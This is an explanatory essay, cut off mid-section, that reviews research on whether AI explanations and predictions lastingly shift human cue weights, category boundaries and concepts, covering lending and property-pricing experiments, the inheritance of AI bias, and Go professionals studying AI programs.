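# Do AI explanations gradually reshape human concepts toward the model's?

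## What would it mean for a person's concepts to move toward a model's?

Concept shift is a lasting change in a person's words, cue weights, category boundaries or categories toward those of an AI model. It might happen to people who study a model's explanations, or to people who work beside a model for years, such as a Go player who reviews every game with a program or a bank employee who sees a credit score with reasons attached. The change could be useful, since a model may have found distinctions that people missed, but a person who sorts cases as the model does may also struggle to notice when the model sorts them wrongly.

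### Concepts and ontologies

A concept is a mental category or unit of knowledge that a person uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Someone with the concept of a bird can recognise one and guess that it may fly off. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the information stored behind it. Psychologists argued for decades about what that information is. Eleanor Rosch proposed prototypes, sets of typical features, which fit the finding that people are slower and less accurate at classifying atypical members of a category, such as penguins among birds. Other psychologists proposed remembered examples, or small theories about causes (children insist that a skunk which has come to look like a cat is still a skunk). Most researchers now accept that people use all of these, depending on the occasion. People also seem to have concepts for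 which they have no word, so their vocabulary and their concepts can change separately.

An ontology is the whole set of categories and relations by which a person or a model divides up a domain. The term began in philosophy as a name for theories of what exists. For computing, *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009) defines it as a specification of the concepts and relationships that someone uses to model a domain. A bank's ontology of borrowers might include salaried and self-employed applicants, secured and unsecured loans, and the relation between a borrower and a guarantor. Engineers write such a scheme down, but researchers have to infer a neural network's ontology from its behaviour and internal activity.

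### How a network represents things

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers called activations, which are its representations of that input. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a concept vector. If *z* is the list of activations for some input and *v* is the concept vector, the product *v · z* measures how strongly the concept is present. The assumption holds for many features but not all. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a straight direction is found depends on the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data. Single neurons don't reliably correspond to single concepts, because networks appear to store more features than they have neurons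 by using overlapping directions. This idea is known as superposition, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains it briefly.

A neural network can represent the same information as a person but divide it into different concepts. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied a small network that earlier researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of previous moves alone. People describe each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property off the network's activations, recovered these colours with about 75% accuracy. A probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, exceeded 99%. Pushing the activations along the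 directions this second probe found also changed the moves the network predicted, so the network was using the distinction. A more complicated probe could still recover the colours, so the network had kept that information but organised it by whose turn it was.

Arithmetic is a stranger case, because some language models add in ways unlike the carrying method children learn in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. A model analyzed by the interpretability company Goodfire computes 6 + 8 by finding several remainders of the sum in parallel, including those on division by 2 (0), by 5 (4) and by 10 (4).

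People and models also differ on ordinary categories. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures with simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Human choices depended mostly on what the objects were. The network's choices depended much more on how the objects looked (round, green, stringy), and four other networks showed the same tendency. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models on classic categorisation data covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' groupings agreed with the human ones well above chance, but for most models the correlation with human ratings of how typical each item was, such as how good an example of a bird a robin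 is, stayed below 0.2. These were open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

### Two overlapping sets

A common picture shows two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. It goes back to *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote by the computer scientist Been Kim. It is best known from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of the chess program AlphaZero.

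The overlap, M∩H, contains the concepts that people and the model share. It can be large even without human teaching. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could decode many human chess concepts from the program's network, which was trained without human games. H−M contains the concepts that only people have, and M−H contains those that a model uses and people do not yet have. The standard example of a machine-only concept is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

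The picture is a little too simple because it treats concepts as separate items that are either inside a circle or outside it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on careful inspection. In their example, a machine's concept of positive sentiment is not quite the human one. The typicality results also suggest such differences. The overlap therefore probably consists of near matches, and human concepts could move in several ways. H could grow into M−H, a near match could become closer, or a concept in H−M could fall out of use because the model's output never uses it. This last change would be easy to miss because no new concept appears.

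### The explanations people meet

Sometimes people get only a prediction, such as a score, a label or a recommended move, with no explanation. This is an important comparison because people may pick up a model's tendencies from its outputs alone.

Feature attributions give the amount by which each input feature raised or lowered a prediction. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, recur in experiments on people. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula that holds near that one case. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case among the features. Suppose a credit model predicts an 8% risk of default on average and 15% for a certain shop. SHAP might assign +6 points to swings in the shop's bank balance, +3 to recent loan applications and −2 to its twelve years of trading, which add up to the 7-point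 difference. Because such methods build a simplified stand-in for the model, the stand-in may not be accurate, as Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept frustration*. An explanation is called faithful if it matches the computation behind the output.

Explanations by example show a person similar past cases, or the training items that most influenced the prediction. The person then has to work out what the examples have in common. Concept vectors can name this common property if people already have a word for it ("the model relied on stripes"), or pick out cases that share an unnamed property. But in *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation indicated that an AI had used the background of a scene in its decision.

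Game programs display search lines, the sequences of moves they predict, along with a verdict. In Go, the verdict is usually an estimated probability of winning. The earlier version of the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), prints a line that starts with a quiet queen move, runs for fifteen moves counting both sides, and ends "White is better". The line includes no explanation, so a player who wants one has to construct it.

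Finally, language models produce written reasoning in ordinary sentences. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, contrast fixed explanations such as highlighted pixels, which look much the same to every viewer, with a conversation in which the model adapts its explanation to what the user already knows. An adapted explanation is easy to absorb because it uses the user's own vocabulary, but for the same reason it may convey little of the model's own concepts. Its fluency is also no evidence that it is faithful to how the model works.

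### Four depths of change

Suppose a loan officer has assessed small businesses for ten years. Her bank adopts an AI credit model that attaches feature attributions to every score. The model gives great weight to swings in the applicant's bank balance, which she had always treated as minor.

The shallowest change is in her words. She starts to write "balance volatility" in her files instead of "patchy cash flow", but refuses exactly the applicants she would have refused before. Shared words are weak evidence of shared concepts. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has less text and bolder shapes in mind, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. They use the same phrase with different relevant features and priorities.

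A deeper change is in cue weights. A researcher could take a few hundred of her past decisions and fit a formula such as

risk = *a* × balance swings + *b* × debt − *c* × years of trading

to see how much each cue counts for her. If years of trading used to count twice as much as balance swings, and the proportion is now reversed, as it is in the model, her weights have moved. She may not know it. People can change what they attend to without changing what they say they attend to.

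Category boundaries can move too. The officer has always distinguished seasonal businesses from unstable ones. She used to consider an ice-cream stall with an empty account every February clearly seasonal. Now she calls it unstable, though she still has the same two categories. This depth is hard to distinguish from the previous one, because new weights will usually shift some boundaries too. But a boundary can move alone if she keeps her weights and lowers the level of risk at which she calls a business unstable.

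The deepest change is the addition of a new category. Suppose the model has in effect grouped together firms that pay small bills early and large ones late, a type the officer didn't have. After seeing enough of these firms side by side, she begins to recognise them, names them, and forms other expectations about them, for instance that they will soon ask for a larger overdraft. A new category can also change how the old ones relate. Parisini and colleagues imagine a flatworlder who knows only the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. The flatworlder can't make sense of a diver who gets closer to both at once. Adding the concept of depth removes the contradiction and changes how the two distances relate.

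A person doesn't have to pass through these depths in order. Chess and Go players, for example, could well learn a new pattern long before anyone names it.

### Reliance, persuasion and loss of skill

Reliance, persuasion and loss of skill can all look like concept shift from outside. Reliance means following an AI's output while it is available. If the officer approves whatever the model approves, but decides just as she did ten years ago on a day when the system is down, her concepts have not moved. Persuasion changes a belief and can leave her categories unchanged. A well-argued paragraph might convince her that this particular stall will fail, or that restaurants are a bad risk this year, while she still thinks about it in the terms she always used. Loss of skill is a decline through lack of practice. She reads accounts less well than before, but her new mistakes are scattered and do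 not resemble the model's.

She may also come to understand the model without adopting its view. Kim and colleagues want people to build better mental models of AI systems, which is different from agreeing with those systems. If an officer can predict that the model will refuse the ice-cream stall but thinks the refusal is silly, she has learned a good deal about the model's concepts while keeping her own.

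### Three tests

Three questions help tell these cases apart. Does the change last after the AI is removed? Does it carry over to examples the person never saw with the model's help? Does it follow the model even where the model is wrong?

| What happened | After the AI is removed | On new cases | Where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The change disappears | No change without the AI | The person copies the error only while the AI is available |
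| Persuasion | The belief may last | It reaches only cases the belief covers | The person repeats the errors that the argument contained |
| Loss of skill | The decline lasts | Judgement is worse generally | Errors increase in no particular direction |
| Learning about the world | The change lasts | It carries over | The person does not share the error |
| Learning the model's concepts | The change lasts | It carries over | The person shares the error |

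The question about errors is the most informative, because any good teacher would produce lasting and general improvement. If the officer gets better at spotting firms that will default, she and the model will agree more often, but they may agree only because both are now closer to the truth. Cases where the model is wrong can distinguish the two explanations. For example, a model trained on years in which lockdowns ruined many seasonal businesses might overrate the risk of seasonal trade. The officer could then assess a set of sound seasonal firms with the model switched off. If she now refuses firms that she would once have accepted, and that went on to repay their loans, she has adopted the model's error.

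This test needs a comparison group who saw the same loan outcomes without the model, because the officer might have lived through the same lockdowns and drawn the same mistaken lesson by herself. A negative result also wouldn't prove that she learned nothing from the model, since she may have adopted its useful distinctions and rejected the bad ones. Finally, someone has to know where the model is wrong. Loan outcomes eventually reveal a lending model's errors, but errors are harder to find in chess and Go, where programs outplay every human. Experimenters there may have to look for known blind spots or plant mistakes on purpose.

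## Do explanations change people's judgement after the AI is gone?

Researchers can test whether a change outlasts the AI by measuring how people decide on their own, giving them an AI for a while, then removing it and measuring again. If one group saw explanations and another saw only predictions, a difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the explanations. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran two such experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*, the first with laypeople and the second with property professionals.

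### Lending to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people on an online platform played investors. In each round, an investor had 10 units and could either keep them or hand them to a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower kept the money. Investing therefore returns 20 × *p* units on average, where *p* is the chance of repayment, so an investor who cares only about money should invest whenever *p* is above one half. The borrowers were real people who had committed to their choice in an earlier study.

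Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, among them competitiveness, patience, agreeableness and whether the borrower had older siblings. The researchers chose traits with no obvious link to repayment, so that participants would have few firm opinions about them. The experiment had three stages:

- In Stage I, each participant decided about ten borrowers alone.
- In Stage II, each participant decided about twenty new borrowers with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. The other group saw the same prediction plus a LIME attribution for every trait, drawn as a coloured bar.
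- In Stage III, the AI was gone and the ten borrowers from Stage I came back in a new order. The researchers did not point this out.

Nobody learned during the game whether a borrower had repaid, so the AI was the only source of new information about which traits mattered.

Bauer and colleagues then estimated how much each trait changed a participant's probability of investing. While the AI was running, predictions without explanations tended to make people rely less on the traits, presumably because they could rely on the prediction instead. Explanations shifted the weights in the direction the bars showed. The model treated competitiveness as evidence against repayment and patience as evidence for it, and the weights people gave these traits rose by 240% and 95%, respectively. The weight on agreeableness, which participants had relied on most and the model hardly used, fell by 45%. These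 changes could still have been reliance on the AI, since the bars were on the screen.

In Stage III, after the AI was gone, the group that had seen opaque predictions showed no significant change from Stage I. The group that had seen explanations still gave competitiveness 148.6% more weight than in Stage I and patience 59.4% more, but the weight it gave agreeableness returned to roughly the Stage I level. Each percentage is relative to that trait's own starting weight, and agreeableness started with far more weight than the others.

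Opaque predictions probably taught so little here because each one is only a yes or no about a person with ten traits. Working out ten weights from twenty such answers would be difficult with a computer and nearly impossible in one's head, whereas the bars show how much every trait contributed each time. Bauer and colleagues similarly argue that people can replace their own expectation with a bare prediction, but need an explanation to compare the AI's logic with theirs.

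The return of agreeableness is harder to explain. Bauer and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. Participants already distrusted competitive borrowers and trusted patient ones, and the bars matched those beliefs, but the bar for agreeableness contradicted their strongest belief. This is plausible, but the game can't rule out that a long coloured bar is simply easier to notice and remember than one of almost no length. People may also find it easier to start using a trait than to stop using one, whatever they believed beforehand.

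### Why the investors got worse

The explanations also made people worse at the game. The share of decisions that earned the most money was as follows:

| Group | Stage I, alone | Stage II, with the AI | Stage III, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque predictions | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions with explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The AI was right about 69% of borrowers, so anyone who copied it would have beaten both groups. But participants who saw explanations gave its predictions 27% less weight than those who didn't, even though both groups expected the predictions to be about equally accurate.

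Most of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. The model often predicted that these people would repay, because their other traits outweighed their competitiveness. Participants who saw the bars overruled such predictions 46.5% of the time and got 53.5% of these decisions right. The other group overruled them 21.2% of the time and got 78.9% right. In Stage III, participants who had seen the bars were still suspicious, investing with 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 54.7% in the other group. The most competitive borrowers actually repaid almost as often as everyone else (77.4% against 79.8%).

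Competitiveness accounts for only part of the loss. In Stage III, the group that had seen explanations also judged other borrowers less accurately (59.5% against 62.8%), although it invested with about the same share of them. Bauer and colleagues suggest that these participants had narrowed their attention to the few traits that they or the AI considered important.

How much accuracy fell probably depends a lot on this particular game. Nearly four in five borrowers repaid, so a person who always invested would have been right almost 80% of the time, and any added suspicion lowered accuracy. If competitive borrowers had really defaulted more often, the same change in weights might have helped. It is therefore safer to generalise the change in weights than the fall in accuracy.

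### Property experts and the updating formula

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues tested whether experts' judgement would shift too. They recruited 153 people through a German property association. The participants, who averaged nearly fourteen years in the industry, estimated the listing price per square metre of real flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green voters was below, at or above the city average.

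This time the researchers measured beliefs directly. Each expert used sliders to state how many euros each feature added to or took off a flat's price, both before and after pricing eight flats. One group priced the flats without help, a second saw only the AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with a SHAP value in euros for each of the three features. Stated beliefs changed by an average of 299 euros in the third group, 166 in the unaided group and 165 in the predictions-only group. So some of the change came from people answering the same question differently the second time, and seeing predictions alone did not increase this variation.

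To describe the direction of the change, Bauer and colleagues used a simple updating formula:

posterior = *a* × prior + (1 − *a*) × explanation

Here the prior is what the expert believed before seeing the explanation, the posterior is what they believed afterwards, and *a* is the weight they keep on the prior. The expert ignores the explanation if *a* = 1 and adopts it outright if *a* = 0. The estimates imply that seeing explanations moved about a quarter of the weight from the prior to the explanation.

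For example, suppose an expert believes that a high share of Green voters adds 200 euros per square metre. In the experiment, the average SHAP value for this feature was about +652 euros. With *a* = 0.75, the new belief is

0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 652 = 150 + 163 = 313 euros.

The expert has closed a quarter of the gap, which is the extra effect of seeing explanations compared with seeing predictions alone. In the fuller version of the analysis, the total fitted weights for the group that saw explanations were about 0.52 on the prior and 0.37 on the explanation. These don't quite add up to one, so the formula is a simplification. It also describes one round of exposure, and the experiment did not test whether a second round would close another quarter of the remaining gap.

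### Who learns what from the same explanation

Because the experts had stated their beliefs in euros, Bauer and colleagues could test for confirmation bias more directly. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for instance if both gave Green voters a positive effect on prices. About half of the explanations were confirming. A confirming explanation had a weight of about 0.47 in the expert's later belief, compared with about 0.30 for a conflicting one.

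The difference was much larger for beliefs that the experts held confidently, where confirming explanations had a weight of about 0.45 and conflicting ones only about 0.15. For beliefs they were unsure about, the weight did not differ significantly between confirming and conflicting explanations.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine two confident experts, one who thinks that a high Green share adds 200 euros and one who thinks that it subtracts 200. Both see a SHAP value of +652. Putting the two weights into the updating formula, the first ends up at

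0.55 × 200 + 0.45 × 652 ≈ 403 euros,

and the second at

0.85 × (−200) + 0.15 × 652 ≈ −72 euros.

Both have moved toward the model, but they began 400 euros apart and are now 475 apart. So people who study the same explanations don't necessarily come to think more alike. Bauer and colleagues similarly conclude that in companies, an individual's decisions may become more consistent while the decisions of different employees become less alike.

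They also treat the asymmetry as irrational, arguing that a rational observer would not give evidence more weight for agreeing with a prior belief. This seems a bit strict. The experts had no feedback on whether the AI was any good, so a confident expert who saw an attribution with the wrong sign could reasonably conclude that the model was poor. The pattern may be partly bias and partly sensible suspicion of an untested source, and the data don't separate the two.

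### A lesson that travelled too far

At the end, each expert priced one more flat without any aid. The flat was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The model's training data included nothing from Chemnitz, and the researchers' checks found that different features drive prices there.

The explained group still applied what it had learned. For a flat in a district with few Green voters, these experts gave an average price of 3,140 euros per square metre, compared with 4,752 in the unaided group and 5,141 in the opaque group. For a district with many Green voters, they gave 6,092 euros, compared with 5,231 and 4,600. The two prices differed by almost 3,000 euros among experts who had seen explanations and by under 500 among those who had worked unaided. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had implied a difference of only about 1,265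 euros, so the experts seem to have exaggerated the pattern as well as applying it elsewhere.

These results are tentative because different experts priced different flats, so each average rests on few people, and the result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. The group that saw explanations also priced flats no less accurately overall. But the effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. This is what one would expect if they had learned how much the model relied on that cue, but not where the model applied, and so kept giving the cue its new weight in a new market.

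### Taking the cue without the model

In both experiments, participants changed how they weighted the cues. The experiments could hardly have shown a deeper change, because the researchers fixed the list of traits and features in advance, so participants could not acquire a category missing from it.

Even as a shift in cue weights, the change in the investment game was odd, because many participants seem to have moved toward a cue that the explanation highlighted while overruling the prediction that the cue had helped to produce. Suppose the model starts from an average repayment chance of 62% and the borrower is very competitive. Competitiveness lowers the prediction by 12 points, patience raises it by 11 and the other traits raise it by 9, so the prediction is 70%. The sensible reading is that this borrower is a good bet despite being competitive. Many participants apparently saw the long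 bar against the borrower and refused to invest.

So the participants did not acquire the model's ontology, or even its way of sorting borrowers into good and bad risks. Their new mistakes also fail the test of shared errors, because the model had judged many of those borrowers correctly. The participants took one piece of the model without the pieces that balanced it, and the way they then sorted borrowers was neither the model's nor their own earlier one. LIME makes this easier because its simple formula leaves out how the traits interact.

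A game study shows a similar split between knowing facts about a model and being able to think as it does. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) had 69 people with no AI background watch two programs play a version of noughts and crosses on a board of nine columns and four rows, where four in a row wins. The program under study scored each square by subtracting its estimated chance of losing from its estimated chance of winning, and chose its moves by these scores. Both groups of participants saw charts of the scores, but one group also saw exact percentages and a list of the five best-scoring moves from the program's last turn.

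The richer display improved people's descriptions of the program. The group that saw it averaged 129 points, against 109 for the other group, on a scale that rewarded correct statements and penalised wrong ones. In particular, they more often noticed that the program ignored its opponent's moves. But when they predicted the program's next move, their average error was slightly larger (0.126 against 0.113). This difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.089), so it is weak evidence that the richer explanations did harm, though it suggests that they didn't help.

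Hamid and colleagues have better evidence for a likely cause. People with the richer display were significantly more likely to predict a move from its list of five, which was out of date once the opponent had moved. Before one turn, the right square was not on the list, and 20 of the 34 people without the list predicted that square, compared with 8 of the 35 people with it. As with the competitive borrowers, people used the most visible part of the explanation where it did not apply. The study measured how well people understood the program, not whether they would play differently themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about concept shift. An earlier experiment by Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, found that explanations could help people understand an AI assistant without improving their performance at the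 task.

Memory may be one reason why people keep a cue but forget the structure around it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of small neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. The explanations were lists of weights, decision trees (chains of if-then rules), or a combination of the two. People were significantly worse at predicting the network's output when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it. People given weights did not show this drop. A rule such as "if the cap is wide and the stem is short, then..." loses its meaning if one forgets a step, while "competitiveness counts against repayment" is easy to remember in full. Feature attributions may therefore be unusually likely to influence people after the AI is gone, though Rawshan and colleagues tested people's predictions of the AI and not their own later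 judgements.

People also have to look at an explanation before they can learn from it. Outside the laboratory, most learning from explanations would be incidental, picked up while people are trying to get a task done. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found out by accident how little attention people can pay to explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

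That failure rate is probably extreme, because the instruction appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, people took nearly twice as long to make their final decision. If participants mostly glance at explanations, they will mostly notice the longest bar or the largest number, which fits what the investors retained. In that case, Bauer's results may also overstate what happens in an office, since the investors had received detailed instructions on how to read the bars.

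### Learning from bare answers

The null results for opaque predictions might suggest that without explanations people's judgement stays as it was. Two sets of experiments show otherwise.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested 1,401 people in a series of experiments. In the first, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but an initial group of fifty people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and an overall tendency is one of the few reliable predictors in noisy data.

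Another fifty people then worked with this network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer with no reason for it, and could then change theirs. The first answer is the important measure because they gave it before seeing the network's answer for that set of faces. These people answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the network, 50.7% during the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% by the last block.

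People who went through the same procedure with other people's answers showed no such drift. Part of the difference came from the answers, since the network's were more biased and more consistent than people's. Another part came from the network being labelled as an AI, since its bias still spread, but less, when the researchers presented it as a human participant.

A second experiment used a field of moving dots. Participants estimated what percentage moved to the right and saw an algorithm's estimate only after answering. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points after thirty trials and about 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm reduced people's errors. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them about equally.

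The AI remained part of the procedure throughout these two experiments, so they show that its influence carries over to new items but not that it lasts. The third experiment comes closer to testing whether it lasts. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. After the pictures were gone, they chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A control group that had looked at abstract patterns didn't change significantly. Participants' idea of a typical financial manager had shifted, though the category itself was the same. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

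Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, took the AI away altogether. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient was ill, and for the other half the colours were reversed. Everyone practised the rule first and had to show they could apply it. An AI then labelled each picture "positive" or "negative", without giving reasons. It was right about every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always labelled wrongly.

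In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help got 35% of these 40/60 pictures wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. After the help stopped, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was removed, not a significant fall. People who did that task alone before using the AI got only 7% of the 40/60 pictures wrong.

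Vicente and Matute also included pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and which the AI had never labelled. Participants who had worked with the AI were more likely to give these pictures the label that the AI had mistakenly given to others. In the later experiment, they did so for an average of 3.7 of the five pictures, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet worked with it.

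This suggests that some participants had moved the category boundary between the two diagnoses to a lower proportion of dark cells, even though they had learned the correct rule at the start. The AI's mistakes all leaned the same way, so it had given each participant one label more often than the other. Participants might just have got into the habit of choosing that label, but this seems less likely because they rarely chose it wrongly for pictures with only 30% dark cells.

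Vicente and Matute suggest that people may instead have stopped looking carefully and needed time to take back control of the task. Errors halved in the earlier experiment, which fits this account. But in the later one, participants worked alone for forty pictures and their errors did not decline significantly, which fits a changed criterion better. Either way, noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to protect people, since about four in five participants in the later experiment reported noticing some.

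*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three new experiments with the same task. People acquired less of the bias when the instructions emphasised how often the AI was wrong than when they emphasised how often it was right, although the two statements were equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

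### Why bare answers moved a boundary but not a set of weights

These results are compatible with Bauer's if different kinds of concept shift can need different input. In the tissue task, only the proportion of dark cells mattered, so a wrong label on a 40/60 picture pointed to one possible adjustment, a lower cut-off. The face and dot tasks were similar because participants could copy a consistent bias in the AI's answers by shifting their own answers in the same direction. In the investment game, a surprising prediction could have been due to any of ten traits or some combination of them, so participants would not have known what to change in their own judgement. Explanations removed this ambiguity. Professional Go provides a similar comparison outside the laboratory, between seeing only a program's moves and seeing its reasoning.

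The model in Bauer's game also had less of a bias for participants to pick up. The reported accuracy figures imply that it predicted repayment for roughly 62% of borrowers, and participants had been investing with roughly 65% from the start, so someone who absorbed the model's general tendency would have changed very little. The AI in the tissue task, by contrast, made the same mistake on the same kind of picture every time.

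The amount of exposure probably matters too. Bauer's investors saw twenty predictions and the property experts saw eight. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the bias was barely visible after fifty trials and became large only over the next 250. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because thirty trials with a biased algorithm were enough to shift people's estimates of the moving dots.

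Bauer's null result does not rule out a small effect. Among the property experts who saw opaque predictions, beliefs moved toward the SHAP values they had never seen, with an estimated extra weight of 0.08. That is a third of the further weight that seeing the explanations added, and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A small effect would not be surprising, since an expert who keeps seeing high prices for flats in Green districts might eventually connect the two without seeing a SHAP value.

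Explanations are probably not necessary for concept shift in general. Repeated answers can move a category's boundary or change what seems typical of it, and people may not notice how far their judgement has shifted. Explanations seem to matter much more when the change concerns which of several cues to use. This distinction is an inference from studies that also differ in other ways, because no experiment here combined many cues, a consistent model error, and explanations for only half of the participants in one task.

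Experts with long exposure to a model may infer more from its answers alone than Bauer's participants did. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. A case study can't exclude other causes, but the clinicians, unlike Bauer's investors, had deep knowledge of the cases and many chances to compare the model's answers with their own.

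## What changed in Go once professionals could study the machine's reasoning?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory. Play usually starts in the corners, and over the centuries players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that should leave both sides equally well off. Professionals memorise many of them and stop using any that turn out to favour one side.

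Go is a good place to look for concept shift because professionals study with AI but play tournaments without it. Any change in their tournament games has persisted without the AI's help. Databases also hold nearly every move of professional games going back decades, so researchers can compare play before and after AI programs arrived.

### Two programs, nineteen months apart

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind released records of its games but never the program itself, and players argued about the purpose of its stranger moves. Leela Zero, a free program built on similar methods, came out in October 2017. When used with a display tool such as Lizzie, it shows several candidate moves for any position, with the estimated chance of winning after each and the predicted sequence of moves that follows.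 Players can also try a move of their own and see how far the estimate drops.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, treated the two releases as a natural experiment, with moves alone first and something closer to reasoning later. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020, and had Leela Zero choose its own move in each position. They then calculated what they call the Human-AI Gap:

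gap = *V*(position after the AI's move) − *V*(position after the player's move)

Here *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the AI's move would give the player a 54% chance and the player's own move gives 50%, the gap is 4 percentage points. If the two moves are the same, the gap is zero. The gap averaged 3.52 points across the whole dataset.

The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st to the 140th move, the curves showing the gap before AI and after Leela Zero overlap.

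South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little time and no powerful computer for studying Go. Shin and colleagues compared players who were serving with players who had access to the programs. Those with access narrowed the gap after Leela Zero came out, while those in the military hardly improved. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that access reduced the gap by an extra 0.278 points per move after October 2017. Between the two releases, the estimate is 0.076 points, not significantly different from zero. Military service itself probably doesn't explain the result, since players who served in 2015 showed no significant decline.

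This is fairly good evidence that access to the programs mattered, but weaker evidence that seeing moves alone taught players nothing. The 0.076 estimate has a standard error of 0.133, so the true effect in that period could plausibly have been as large as the later one.

Professionals also had some access to machine reasoning between the two releases. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date the change to February 2017, when an update to an older public program called Leela gave players win probabilities for alternative moves. After this update, the average gap in the first 30 moves of a game fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement was larger in China and South Korea than in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower. The two teams agree that professionals changed after tools became public, but their dates for the change differ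 by eight months.

### Reasoning, feedback or practice

Leela Zero's release changed several things at once, and players in the military missed all of them. Comparing these players with others therefore can't show whether seeing the program's reasoning was what helped.

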